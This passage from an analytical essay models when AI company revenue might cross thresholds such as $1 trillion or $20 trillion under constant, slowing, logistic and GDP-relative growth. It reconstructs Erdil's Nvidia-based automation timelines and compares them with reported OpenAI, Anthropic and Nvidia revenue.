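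If revenue grows 1.3x a year, the tenfold disagreement moves the extrapolated date by almost nine years, and Larsen's hundredfold range moves it by more than 17. A forecaster who expects growth like that has to care about the threshold. Two people who disagree about whether the threshold matters may therefore really disagree about growth.

A higher threshold also requires fast growth to last longer. In the common example, AI revenue must keep tripling for 2.1 years to reach $1 trillion, for 4.2 years to reach $10 trillion and for 6.3 years to reach $100 trillion. The formula adds 2.1 years for each step, but it doesn't account for the growing chance that the tripling stops before revenue reaches the threshold.

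Recent quarters include both fast growth and signs that it may not last. Anthropic's revenue grew by around 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times, down from more than 140 percent in the quarter before. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7x in a year, and raising the threshold tenfold would delay the date by a year and a half. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November, and at zero growth the formula gives no date for any threshold above today's revenue.

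## If growth slows as revenue rises, each tenfold rise costs more than the last

The constant-growth formula uses a single growth rate. If growth slows as revenue rises, the date for a threshold depends on the whole path revenue takes to reach it. Raising the threshold slightly delays that date by the proportional increase in the threshold divided by the growth rate at the moment revenue crosses it.

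To see why, start with revenue growing at a continuous rate g. In a short time Δt it rises by a proportion of about g × Δt, so it needs p ÷ g years to rise by a small proportion p. Now suppose a forecaster raises the threshold by p. Revenue follows the same path as before up to the old threshold, and the only extra time is what it needs for the last stretch:

delay = p ÷ g,

where g is the growth rate at the threshold. If revenue is tripling every year when it gets there, raising the threshold by 1 percent delays the date by about three days. If revenue is growing by 25 percent a year, the same change costs 16 days. Growth before the crossing affects the date itself but not this delay.

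To find how long a large rise takes, the forecaster splits it into many small ones, divides each by the growth rate at that level of revenue, and adds up the results. The delay is the integral of 1/g over the logarithm of revenue. If g never changes, a tenfold rise takes ln(10) ÷ g, as in the constant-growth formula. If g falls as revenue rises, each tenfold rise takes longer than the one before.

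### Three ways to extend Nvidia's revenue

Erdil drew three paths from Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 to $20 trillion, his threshold for the automation of remote work. One continues the exponential growth and reaches the threshold in seven to eight years. Another is a straight line, which would take centuries at the pace Nvidia had kept since early 2023, when it began adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter.

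Erdil rejects both the exponential path and the straight line. The exponential path does not account for the slowdown already visible in Nvidia's accounts, and growth this fast usually slows as revenue rises, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He thinks the straight line is too pessimistic because AI that automates work across the whole economy would increase output, which companies could reinvest in chips, factories and better technology.

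He considers a path between a straight line and an exponential most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. On a straight line, the growth rate falls by 50 percent per doubling, because revenue doubles while the yearly increase in dollars stays the same. On an exponential path, the growth rate stays constant.

Another of his observations suggests why growth might not speed up before then. The AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, or the equivalent in other chips. That figure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, even though the models had improved enormously, so revenue had grown only about as fast as the supply of chips. Erdil expects this to change once AI has automated much of the economy, which is too late to bring that automation forward.

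### A formula for slowing growth

All three paths belong to one family, in which the growth rate depends on revenue:

g = g₀ × (R/R₀)^(−a).

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate, R₀ is the starting revenue, and a is the slowdown exponent. The growth rate is constant when a is 0, and revenue rises in a straight line when a is 1. In Erdil's middle path, the growth rate is multiplied by 0.7 each time revenue doubles, so 2^(−a) = 0.7 and a ≈ 0.5146.

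The waiting time t follows from adding up the small delays. Each one is a small rise in ln(R) divided by g, and the sum from R₀ to the threshold T is

t = [(T/R₀)^a − 1] ÷ (a × g₀).

This formula approaches the constant-growth formula as a approaches 0. Solving it for revenue at time t gives R(t) = R₀ × (1 + a × g₀ × t)^(1/a).

Economists have used the same family of curves for whole countries. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argued that growth theory should treat less-than-exponential growth as normal, with steady exponential growth as one special case. They call the exponent the damping coefficient. Fitting output per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War, they found values from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. They don't claim that this describes the data better than a gradual settling into exponential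 growth. Erdil's 0.51 is well inside their range, but economies that began the period growing by 2 to 12 percent a year are a weak guide to an industry that triples each year.

The table applies the formula to the common example, whose growth rate now falls by 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

| Threshold | Wait at a constant 3x a year | Wait if growth slows | Date if growth slows | Yearly growth at the crossing, if growth slows |
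|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.1 years | 4.0 years | September 2030 | 40% |
| $2 trillion | 2.7 years | 6.5 years | February 2033 | 27% |
| $5 trillion | 3.6 years | 11.5 years | February 2038 | 16% |
| $10 trillion | 4.2 years | 17.1 years | October 2043 | 11% |
| $20 trillion | 4.8 years | 25.3 years | December 2051 | 7% |

With slowing growth, revenue takes 13.1 years to go from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, compared with 2.1 years at a constant 3x a year. Raising the threshold from $5 trillion to $10 trillion delays the date by 5.7 years instead of less than eight months. Greenblatt's $2 trillion and Erdil's $20 trillion thresholds describe the same event, but revenue reaches them almost 19 years apart instead of 2.1.

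Each doubling of revenue takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the previous one, and each tenfold rise takes 10^a, or 3.3, times as long. The rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion takes four years, so the rise to $10 trillion takes 13 years and the rise to $100 trillion would take 43.

Most of the slowing happens early. The growth rate halves in the first 1.8 years, again over the next 3.5, and again over the next seven. Revenue in the example therefore grows only 2.4-fold in the first year, to $239 billion, and reaches $435 billion after two years, compared with $900 billion if growth didn't slow. A forecaster who assumed this slowdown would know within a year or two whether the assumption was badly wrong.

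The crossing rule explains the numbers in the last column. When revenue reaches $1 trillion, it is growing by 40 percent a year, so raising the threshold by 10 percent delays the crossing by about three and a half months. At $10 trillion, revenue is growing by 11 percent a year, and the same change delays the crossing by more than 11 months. If revenue grew at a constant 3x a year, the delay would be one month at either threshold.

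### Reconstructing Erdil's dates

Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, and the formula can be used to check whether his middle path is consistent with that estimate. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, the latest before he wrote, or $157 billion at an annual rate. His $20 trillion is 127 times that annual rate.

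Nvidia's accounts contain two possible starting growth rates. Revenue in that quarter was 78 percent higher than a year earlier, and revenue for the full financial year was 114 percent higher. Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in 8.4 years at a constant 78 percent a year, and in 6.4 years at 114 percent. His seven to eight years would require growth of roughly 83 to 100 percent a year. If revenue instead rose by a fixed $80 billion each year, it would take 248 years.

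The middle path takes 37 years if growth starts at 78 percent and 28 years if it starts at 114 percent, both well beyond his median. For the path to take 20 years at this rate of slowing, Nvidia's revenue would have had to be growing almost 3x a year in early 2025, much faster than it was.

The 20-year figure rests at least as much on computing power. Erdil compares chips with human brains at the prices he projects for 20 years ahead, when a dollar would buy about 3 × 10^20 calculations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide about 10^26 calculations per second, 25,000 times what all of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided at the end of 2024. He treats the date when chips overtake brains as a reasonable default for when AI work becomes more economically important than human work.

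His two arguments agree better if Nvidia's revenue has to reach $10 trillion, the chip spending in the computing argument, instead of $20 trillion. On the middle path, revenue reaches $10 trillion in 19 to 25 years. The comparison is rough because Nvidia isn't the only company that sells AI chips, but it suggests that his median corresponds to a threshold about half the size of the one he states.

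He also spreads his forecast widely, giving a 30 percent chance that automation arrives within ten years, which is about what constant growth would produce. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 podcast in which Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts, Erdil gave a later date for a slightly different milestone. He said it would take about 30 years to develop AI that can do any job that could in principle be done remotely, including jobs that people now do on site. That is close to what the middle path implies for $20 trillion.

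Erdil had estimated 40 years in November 2023, and he told Barnett that revenue was probably the most informative reason for the change. He had expected the leading laboratories' growth to slow as they got larger, and thought they might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about a decade. Their growth slowed a little, but less than he expected. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in that range by autumn 2026, three years after his prediction.

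### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia has since published almost two more years of results, enough for a first comparison with the three paths. NVIDIA (2026) reported $68.1 billion for the quarter ending in January 2026, or $272 billion a year. The middle path, which starts at 78 percent growth, gives $261 billion for that date, so Erdil's forecast looked accurate. Annual growth had slowed from 78 to 73 percent.

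Growth then sped up. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which is $463 billion a year and 103 percent more than a year earlier. For that quarter, the straight line gives an annual rate of $297 billion, the middle path $355 billion and constant growth of 78 percent $432 billion. The middle path that starts at 114 percent growth gives $434 billion, which is also below the reported figure. So far Nvidia has stayed closer to the exponential path than to the other two, though 21 months is a short test for a forecast that covers decades.

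The new figures move the slowing forecast much more than the exponential one. If a forecaster restarts both from October 2026, with revenue of $463 billion and growth of 103 percent, the exponential path reaches $20 trillion in February 2032, about 16 months earlier than when it started from January 2025 with growth of 78 percent. The middle path reaches $20 trillion in early 2043 instead of mid-2062, about 19 years earlier.

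The middle path was so sensitive because it had assumed growth would fall to about 53 percent over that year. Restarting it at 103 percent raises the growth rate at every later level of revenue, including the final stretch, where growth is slowest and which takes most of the time. A forecaster who believes in a slowdown should therefore expect to revise the date by many years when revenue over a few quarters is unexpectedly high or low.

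### How much the rate of slowing matters

Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30 percent affects the date but not his conclusion, because any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would put the automation of remote work decades away. The formula makes it easy to test this with other values. The last two columns of the table start from the growth rates in Nvidia's results for January 2025 (78 percent) and October 2026 (103 percent).

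| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Common example, $100 billion to $1 trillion | Common example, $1 trillion to $10 trillion | Nvidia to $20 trillion, from January 2025 | Nvidia to $20 trillion, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 8.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | 12.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 6.5 years | 20.2 years | 10.4 years |
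| 30% | 4.0 years | 13.1 years | 37.4 years | 16.3 years |
| 40% | 5.5 years | 30.0 years | 81.3 years | 28.8 years |

The claim holds only if growth slows sharply. If growth fell by 10 percent each time revenue doubled, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion about 12 years after January 2025, which is closer to the exponential date than to two decades. For the date to be 20 years away, growth has to fall by about 20 percent per doubling if it starts at 78 percent, or by about 25 percent if it starts at 114 percent. With the October 2026 figures, it has to fall by about 34 percent, slightly more than Erdil assumed.

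A weaker version of his broader point holds. Any slowdown lengthens the wait, and slowdowns of 20 to 40 percent lengthen it a great deal, though they seem modest beside the 50 percent of a straight line. But he used the figure to argue for "multi-decade" timelines, and whether the wait is 12 years or 37 depends on the number he set aside.

In the common example, the wait for $1 trillion ranges from 2.1 to 5.5 years across the whole table, while the additional wait for $10 trillion ranges from 2.1 to 30 years. Someone with a low threshold doesn't need a precise estimate of how fast growth slows, because revenue reaches the threshold before growth has had much time to slow.

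### Growth that slows and then settles

Growth in this family never stops slowing. Companies more often slow down for some years and then settle at a steady pace. You and Bye describe such a path as the natural expectation for AI, with revenue growth falling from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50 percent, then to the 20 to 30 percent of mature technology giants. They offer it as an illustration and don't say how long each stage would last.

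Suppose that revenue grows 3x in the first year, 2x in the second and 1.5x in the third, then 25 percent a year. In the common example, revenue reaches $300 billion after one year, $600 billion after two and $900 billion after three. It passes $1 trillion after 3.5 years, $5 trillion after 10.7 and $10 trillion after 13.8. The rise from $1 trillion to $10 trillion takes 10.3 years, about five times as long as at a constant 3x a year.

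These dates are fairly close to the ones for the 30 percent slowdown up to $10 trillion, but they diverge after that. Once growth has settled at 25 percent a year, every further tenfold rise takes 10.3 years, whereas the next one on the 30 percent path takes 43 years.

The final growth rate matters much more for high thresholds than for low ones. If growth settles at 20 percent instead of 30, revenue reaches $1 trillion about two months later and $10 trillion four years later. This is because revenue is already $900 billion when the final stage begins, so it has to grow by only $100 billion to reach $1 trillion but elevenfold to reach $10 trillion.

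The length of the early stages matters even more. If each lasts two years instead of one, revenue is already $8.1 trillion when growth settles at 25 percent. It then reaches $10 trillion after 6.9 years in total, half the 13.8 years it takes with one-year stages. Growth passes through the same rates in the same order in both cases, so a forecaster who predicts that growth will slow to the pace of a mature company also needs to predict the revenue at which it slows to estimate the date.

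### Growth that speeds up

AI revenue growth has recently sped up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1x, then 4.7x, then 7.5x a year as it rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. You and Bye describe a loop that could produce this, in which revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better AI, which earns more revenue.

The formula covers this case if a is negative. Fitting it to those three growth rates, each set against the revenue halfway through its period on a logarithmic scale, gives a value of about −0.2 for a, which means the growth rate rises by about 15 percent each time revenue doubles. This estimate rests on only three points, and the last may already be out of date. You and Bye note that the combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took around four months to double again. Growth may therefore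 have begun to slow within the year, though they warn against reading much into such uncertain figures.

Other forecasters expect a stronger loop, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI. Erdil doubts this could happen much before AI can do remote work in general. He thinks research also needs experiments, which require chips and data that extra AI researchers can't supply by themselves. He still gives about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the ten years after he wrote, progress in algorithms runs ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

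With a at −0.2, the common example reaches $1 trillion after 1.7 years, in May 2028, $10 trillion 1.1 years after that, and $100 trillion another eight months later. Each tenfold rise takes 0.63 times as long as the previous one, so choosing a threshold of $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion delays the date by less than two years. When revenue passed $10 trillion, it would be growing at a rate of almost 16x a year, and raising the threshold by a tenth would delay the date by less than two weeks.

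Taken literally, the formula makes revenue infinite in March 2031, about four and a half years after the start. Because negative exponents give infinite values within a finite time, Groth and colleagues exclude them from their account of long-run growth and allow them only for temporary phases. An accelerating path can therefore describe AI revenue for some years, but only until chips, electricity or customers' money runs short.

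## When a threshold is never reached

The growth paths calculated so far eventually reach every threshold, even the straight line, which takes centuries. Small changes to their formulas remove this property. If growth slows as time passes rather than as revenue rises, or if the market has a limited size, revenue approaches a ceiling and never reaches a threshold above it. A threshold that rises with world GDP can also stay above revenue even while revenue grows.

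### Growth that falls every year

Suppose the growth rate falls by the same percentage each year, whatever revenue does. After t years it is

g(t) = r₀ · e^(−λt),

where r₀ is the growth rate at the start and λ is the decay rate. If growth falls 30 percent a year, e^(−λ) = 0.7 and λ ≈ 0.357. Each year adds 30 percent less growth than the one before, so all the growth that revenue will ever accumulate is a finite amount, r₀/λ. Revenue at time t is

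R(t) = R₀ × exp[(r₀/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))],

and it can never exceed R₀ × exp(r₀/λ). Statisticians call this a Gompertz curve.

In the common example, r₀ is 1.10, so with a 30 percent fall r₀/λ is 3.08. Revenue can then rise at most 22-fold, to about $2.2 trillion. The table gives the ceiling and waiting times for other rates of decay.

| Fall in the growth rate each year | Ceiling | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
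|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,400 trillion | 2.4 years | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 20% | $13.7 trillion | 2.8 years | 7.1 years | 12.3 years |
| 30% | $2.2 trillion | 3.9 years | Never | Never |
| 40% | $0.9 trillion | Never | Never | Never |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the decay rate, which appears in an exponent. At a 10 percent decay rate, the ceiling is about 27 times world GDP, so something else would stop revenue growth first. The ceiling is also sensitive to the starting growth rate. At a 30 percent decay rate, it would be $4.9 trillion if revenue were growing 4x a year instead of 3x, and $0.7 trillion if revenue were growing 2x.

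A forecaster can also use the formula to calculate how fast growth can decay before a threshold becomes unreachable. In the common example, revenue never reaches $1 trillion if growth falls by more than 38 percent a year. The limit is 21 percent for $10 trillion and 19 percent for Erdil's $20 trillion.

For some years, the data would not separate this time-based path from the revenue-based one, on which growth falls 30 percent per doubling. Both reach $1 trillion after about four years and stay within about 11 percent of each other for the first five. After ten years, the revenue-based path is at $4 trillion and the time-based path at $2 trillion. The revenue-based path reaches $10 trillion in its eighteenth year, when the time-based path has almost stopped growing. Slow growth delays the next slowdown on the revenue-based path, but on the time-based path growth keeps slowing even if revenue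 hardly changes. A slowdown that depends on time would make sense if novelty were wearing off, but less sense if AI companies were running out of customers.

### A market of limited size

Economists and marketers usually describe the spread of a product with a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts as exponential growth and flattens as the market fills. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives it by subtracting a small term from exponential growth. With revenue R and a market of size L,

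dR/dt = kR − kR²/L.

While R is small the second term hardly matters. As R approaches L the two terms cancel and growth stops. The yearly growth rate is k × (1 − R/L), so it falls in a straight line as the market fills. The solution is

R(t) = L ÷ [1 + (L/R₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)].

With a ceiling of $5 trillion in the common example, k has to be 1.12 for revenue to be tripling at the start. This is slightly above ln(3) because revenue starts at 2 percent of the ceiling. Revenue passes $1 trillion after 2.2 years, only seven weeks later than at a constant 3x a year. The yearly increase in dollars is largest at the midpoint of $2.5 trillion, which revenue reaches in February 2030. The increase then shrinks, and revenue reaches $4 trillion after 4.7 years, $4.5 trillion after 5.4 years and $4.9 trillion after 6.9 years. It never reaches $5 trillion on the logistic curve, whereas at a constant 3x a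 year it would do so after 3.6 years.

This is a problem for any threshold that equals the whole market. Erdil's $20 trillion threshold is the wage bill of remote work, so it would be the ceiling if AI companies collected all of it. Revenue in the common example would then reach 50 percent of the ceiling after 4.8 years and 90 percent after 6.8 years, but it would never reach 100 percent. A forecaster using such a threshold has to estimate when revenue will reach some fraction of it instead.

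### Estimating the ceiling from early data

Early revenue gives forecasters very little information about a future ceiling. Starting from the common example, revenue reaches $500 billion only about 15 days later with a $5 trillion ceiling than with a $50 trillion one. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in OpenAI's published run rate.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why this happens with S-curves in general. Early data show how fast something grows, but its ceiling depends on a force that slows growth later, which is weak at first and may even be absent. The paper constructs a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows, so even perfect data from the first half would fit every higher ceiling equally well. If AI revenue followed such a curve with a $5 trillion ceiling, it would keep tripling up to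 $2.5 trillion with no sign of slowing.

A related case is a market with two kinds of customer. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in a population where a tenth of the people differed from the rest, and two quite different versions of the model gave the same case numbers for 18 days before diverging. If programmers are the early customers for AI and other office workers respond differently to it, today's revenue is weak evidence of how many of those other workers will pay.

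Researchers have also measured how much data a good estimate needs. Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20 percent with 90 percent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) repeats the rule with 95 percent confidence. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting practice, cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the curve's midpoint. A test in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) found that fits to the left half of the curve may fail completely or give very wide errors.

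These conditions are hard to meet for AI revenue. If the ceiling is $5 trillion, the midpoint is 25 times the starting revenue, so revenue would cross a $1 trillion threshold before a forecaster could learn where the ceiling was. Even at the midpoint, an error of 20 percent would put the ceiling anywhere from $4 trillion to $6 trillion, so a forecaster with a $5 trillion threshold still would not know whether revenue would reach it. The 10 percent accuracy is also optimistic, because reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue differ by $20 billion.

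Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. According to Modis, fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. According to Sandberg and colleagues, early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. For OpenAI and Anthropic, with about $131 billion between them in the autumn of 2026, that would be roughly $260 billion, and the fit would give that figure almost regardless of the true ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless growth is likely to meet strong resistance early on. Modis fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

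Larger misses are common. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the count had passed ten times that number by September 2021.

Forecasters have also fitted S-curves to AI's abilities. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses measurements by the research group METR of the length of tasks AI models can complete. Its fitted curve bends just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and again in the near future. The second bend is weak evidence that a plateau is close, because S-curve fits tend to put a bend there whether or not one is coming, and the model assumes that progress will plateau without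 significant breakthroughs. Extending an exponential is no safer, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, trend extrapolation cannot predict plateaus either.

Knowing something about the process behind a curve improves an estimate of its ceiling more than a better fit does. Sandberg and colleagues sampled five noisy points from the early part of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test makes the method look better than it is, because it ruled out any ceiling above 2 in advance, and a single estimate would have a far larger error than the average. Outside knowledge can also limit the ceiling directly. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and AI companies that only replace remote workers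 cannot for long collect more than those workers' wages. But the share of those wages the companies would keep is unknown, and the ceiling would be $2 trillion if they kept a tenth and $20 trillion if they kept everything.

### Thresholds that grow with the world economy

Some forecasters set the threshold as a share of world GDP, which keeps rising while they wait. Take world GDP of $120 trillion, growing 5 percent a year in money terms, and a threshold of 4 percent of it, which is $4.8 trillion at the start. If revenue grows at a constant rate g and GDP at a rate γ, the wait is

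t = ln(sG₀/R₀) ÷ (g − γ),

where s is the share and G₀ is GDP at the start. In the common example this gives 3.7 years. Revenue takes two months longer than it would to reach a fixed $4.8 trillion, and about a month and a half longer than to reach a fixed $5 trillion. Next to revenue that triples every year, GDP is almost standing still.

If the growth rate falls 30 percent each time revenue doubles, the difference is much larger. Revenue reaches a fixed $5 trillion after 11.5 years but doesn't reach 4 percent of GDP until 19.3 years. By then it is growing about 9 percent a year, so its share of GDP rises slowly. The share peaks at about 5.5 percent after 38 years, when revenue and GDP are growing at the same rate. After that GDP grows faster, so revenue never reaches 8 percent of GDP. It would pass a fixed $9.6 trillion, which is 8 percent of today's GDP, after 16.8 years.

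| World GDP growth, in money terms | 4% of GDP, constant 3x | 4% of GDP, slowing growth | 8% of GDP, slowing growth | Highest share, slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 11.2 years | 16.8 years | No limit |
| 3% | 3.6 years | 14.4 years | 25.6 years | 14.2%, after 64 years |
| 5% | 3.7 years | 19.3 years | Never | 5.5%, after 38 years |
| 7% | 3.8 years | Never | Never | 3.0%, after 27 years |

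If GDP grows 3 percent a year, revenue on the slowing path reaches the 8 percent threshold in 2052. It reaches that threshold only if GDP growth stays below about 4 percent a year. The IMF's table implies growth of 4.4 percent a year in dollars from 2018 to 2025 and projects about 4.6 percent a year to 2031, both slightly above that limit. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives the IMF's October estimate of 2026 GDP as just over $128 trillion. Starting from that figure, with 4.6 percent growth, revenue takes 19.1 years to reach 4 percent of GDP and peaks at 6 percent, so using round numbers changes the results little.

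The familiar 3 percent figure for world growth excludes inflation. The IMF expects real growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). A forecaster who uses real growth also has to subtract inflation from AI revenue growth. That lowers both growth rates equally and leaves the share unchanged, so real growth of 3 percent doesn't justify using the 3 percent row.

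A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, because the longer revenue takes to reach it, the weaker a sign of transformation it becomes. On the slowing path, revenue passes $10 trillion in October 2043. If world GDP grows 5 percent a year, it would be about $276 trillion by then, and $10 trillion would be 3.6 percent of it, less than half the share that $10 trillion represents today.

This affects Erdil's threshold most, because wages generally rise with the economy. If his $20 trillion also rises by 4.6 percent a year, Nvidia's revenue never reaches it on his middle path, even if the projection starts from the company's strong October 2026 results. Revenue peaks at about 12 percent of GDP after 40 years, short of the required 16 percent. If the threshold stays fixed at $20 trillion, revenue reaches it in early 2043.

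### If AI speeds up the whole economy

All these figures assume that world GDP grows at its usual pace whatever AI does, but AI large enough to matter would probably raise growth. If each dollar of AI revenue adds $10 to output, as Greenblatt assumes, then AI revenue of 4 percent of GDP would mean that AI accounts for 40 percent of world output. GDP would be very unlikely to stay on its old trend while AI grew that large.

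Faster GDP growth on its own makes a share threshold harder to reach, as the 7 percent row shows. The reply helps only if the extra output also raises AI revenue faster than it raises GDP. Erdil expects reinvested output to have this effect eventually, but only once AI has automated much of the economy. Someone who expects useful feedback from partial automation would expect revenue to depart from the slowing path well before that path reaches its peak share. In either case, a lasting jump in world growth would appear in GDP statistics, which a forecaster could use to date the transformation without a revenue threshold.

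### New capabilities and new curves

The other reply is that a ceiling applies to a single product, and AI companies keep making new products. You and Bye point out that growth curves are often stacked S-curves. On their account, it matters whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve, as ChatGPT and later coding agents seem to have done, or whether demand for frontier AI as a whole saturates only once.

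Modis describes S-curves that follow one another in this way, and calculates that the smoothest succession has the new curve 3 percent complete when the old one is about 90 percent complete. If the $5 trillion curve in the common example is followed on that schedule by a second one, with a ceiling of $10 trillion and the same k, total revenue reaches $10 trillion after 8.5 years, a level the first curve alone never reaches. When revenue is near $5 trillion, growth drops to about 18 percent a year before recovering to about 36 percent. A forecaster who looked at revenue during the dip would have good reason to think the market was full, even though revenue would double about three years later.

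A forecaster has no data on a product that doesn't exist yet, so the second curve's size and timing are invented. Modis also gives a reason not to add future curves too freely. When marketers asked him how a competitor's powerful new product would affect his forecasts, he asked how often such launches had happened during the years covered by the data. They always said many times, so he told them that the curve already took such launches into account. AI companies have released better models throughout the period of their revenue growth. By his reasoning, an S-curve fitted to total AI revenue already includes the effect of ordinary releases, and only a larger jump would justify adding a new curve.

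## What the record says about whether AI revenue growth will slow

Companies that pass $10 billion in annual revenue have nearly always grown much more slowly afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew faster as they got bigger, until the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. It is hard to tell whether a long slowdown has begun, because Anthropic's growth had already fallen to about the same level at the end of 2025 and then nearly tripled.

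### How fast other large companies grew

In October 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue rose from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, excluding those that grew mainly through mergers. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median revenue growth was 1.3x a year, far below OpenAI's 3x at the time.

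Burnham had no complete database of company revenues, so he asked three AI models for candidates and checked some of the answers by hand. He may have missed some. The seven companies are also unusually successful. Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna all went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years, as Google did, but none of the three has passed $40 billion since. The median for all companies that reach $10 billion would probably be lower than 1.3x.

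Google's revenue history provides a rough check on the rate of slowing that Erdil assumed. Google took at most three years to grow from $1 billion to $10 billion and about ten to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the second tenfold rise took at least 3.3 times as long. Erdil's middle path, where the growth rate falls by 30 percent each time revenue doubles, also gives a ratio of 3.3. One company is weak evidence, but the match suggests that his figure is realistic for a very successful internet business.

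Nvidia did not slow down in this way. Almost all of its rise from $10 billion to $100 billion came in two years near the end, when revenue a little more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Burnham found only two other US companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere did it in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell over the next two years. Outside the US, TikTok's owner ByteDance went from $10 billion to $100 billion in five years, or about 1.6x a year.

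AI companies have since grown faster than all of these precedents. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in ten months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Burnham wrote that OpenAI would do impressively well just to reach $50 billion in 2028, but its annualised revenue had reached that level by October 2026. A growing company's run rate is higher than its yearly revenue, which is the measure in Burnham's sample, but that difference amounts to months, while the gap between Anthropic and the fastest company in the sample is more than six years.

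The histories are better evidence about growth above $100 billion in revenue, which neither AI company has reached yet. Only Nvidia has grown at close to 2x a year at that size, and it is a poor independent precedent because much of its revenue comes from AI companies and their suppliers.

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected its revenue growth to slow from 2.3x in 2026 to 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028, which would take revenue from $13 billion to almost $100 billion. These rates fit the slowdown formula with an exponent of about 0.42, so growth would fall by a quarter each time revenue doubled. If revenue in the common example slowed in the same way, it would reach $10 trillion after 12.8 years, instead of 4.2 years at a constant 3x. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, faster than it had projected.

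### Growth since 2023

You and Bye add OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together because part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with its rival. Combined revenue grew 3.1x in 2024 and at a yearly pace of 7.5x in the first eight months of 2026. They call the latest acceleration astonishing because technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year.

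Revenue growth stopped accelerating during 2026. The two companies' revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to about $55 billion at the end of March, a pace of 11x a year. It then took about four months to reach $105 billion, a pace of 7x. By the end of October it had reached about $131 billion, a pace of 2.4x if the $105 billion dates from the end of July and 2.9x if it dates from the middle of August.

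In dollars, the combined run rate rose by about $8 billion a month in the first quarter, about $12 billion a month from then until the summer, and $9 billion to $10 billion a month after that. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that revenue growth was roughly linear for most of 2026.

### Anthropic's accounts, quarter by quarter

Anthropic's accounts are more reliable than run rates, and they go back far enough to show an earlier slowdown. The third-quarter figures come from Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. The revenue for the other quarters comes from press reports on the company's finances:

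- Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2025.
- Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.
- Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the second and third quarters of 2026.

The figure for the third quarter of 2025 follows from the 1,127 percent yearly rise that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports. The fourth-quarter figure is the $4.59 billion that bdnews24's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives for all of 2025, minus the first three quarters.

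| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
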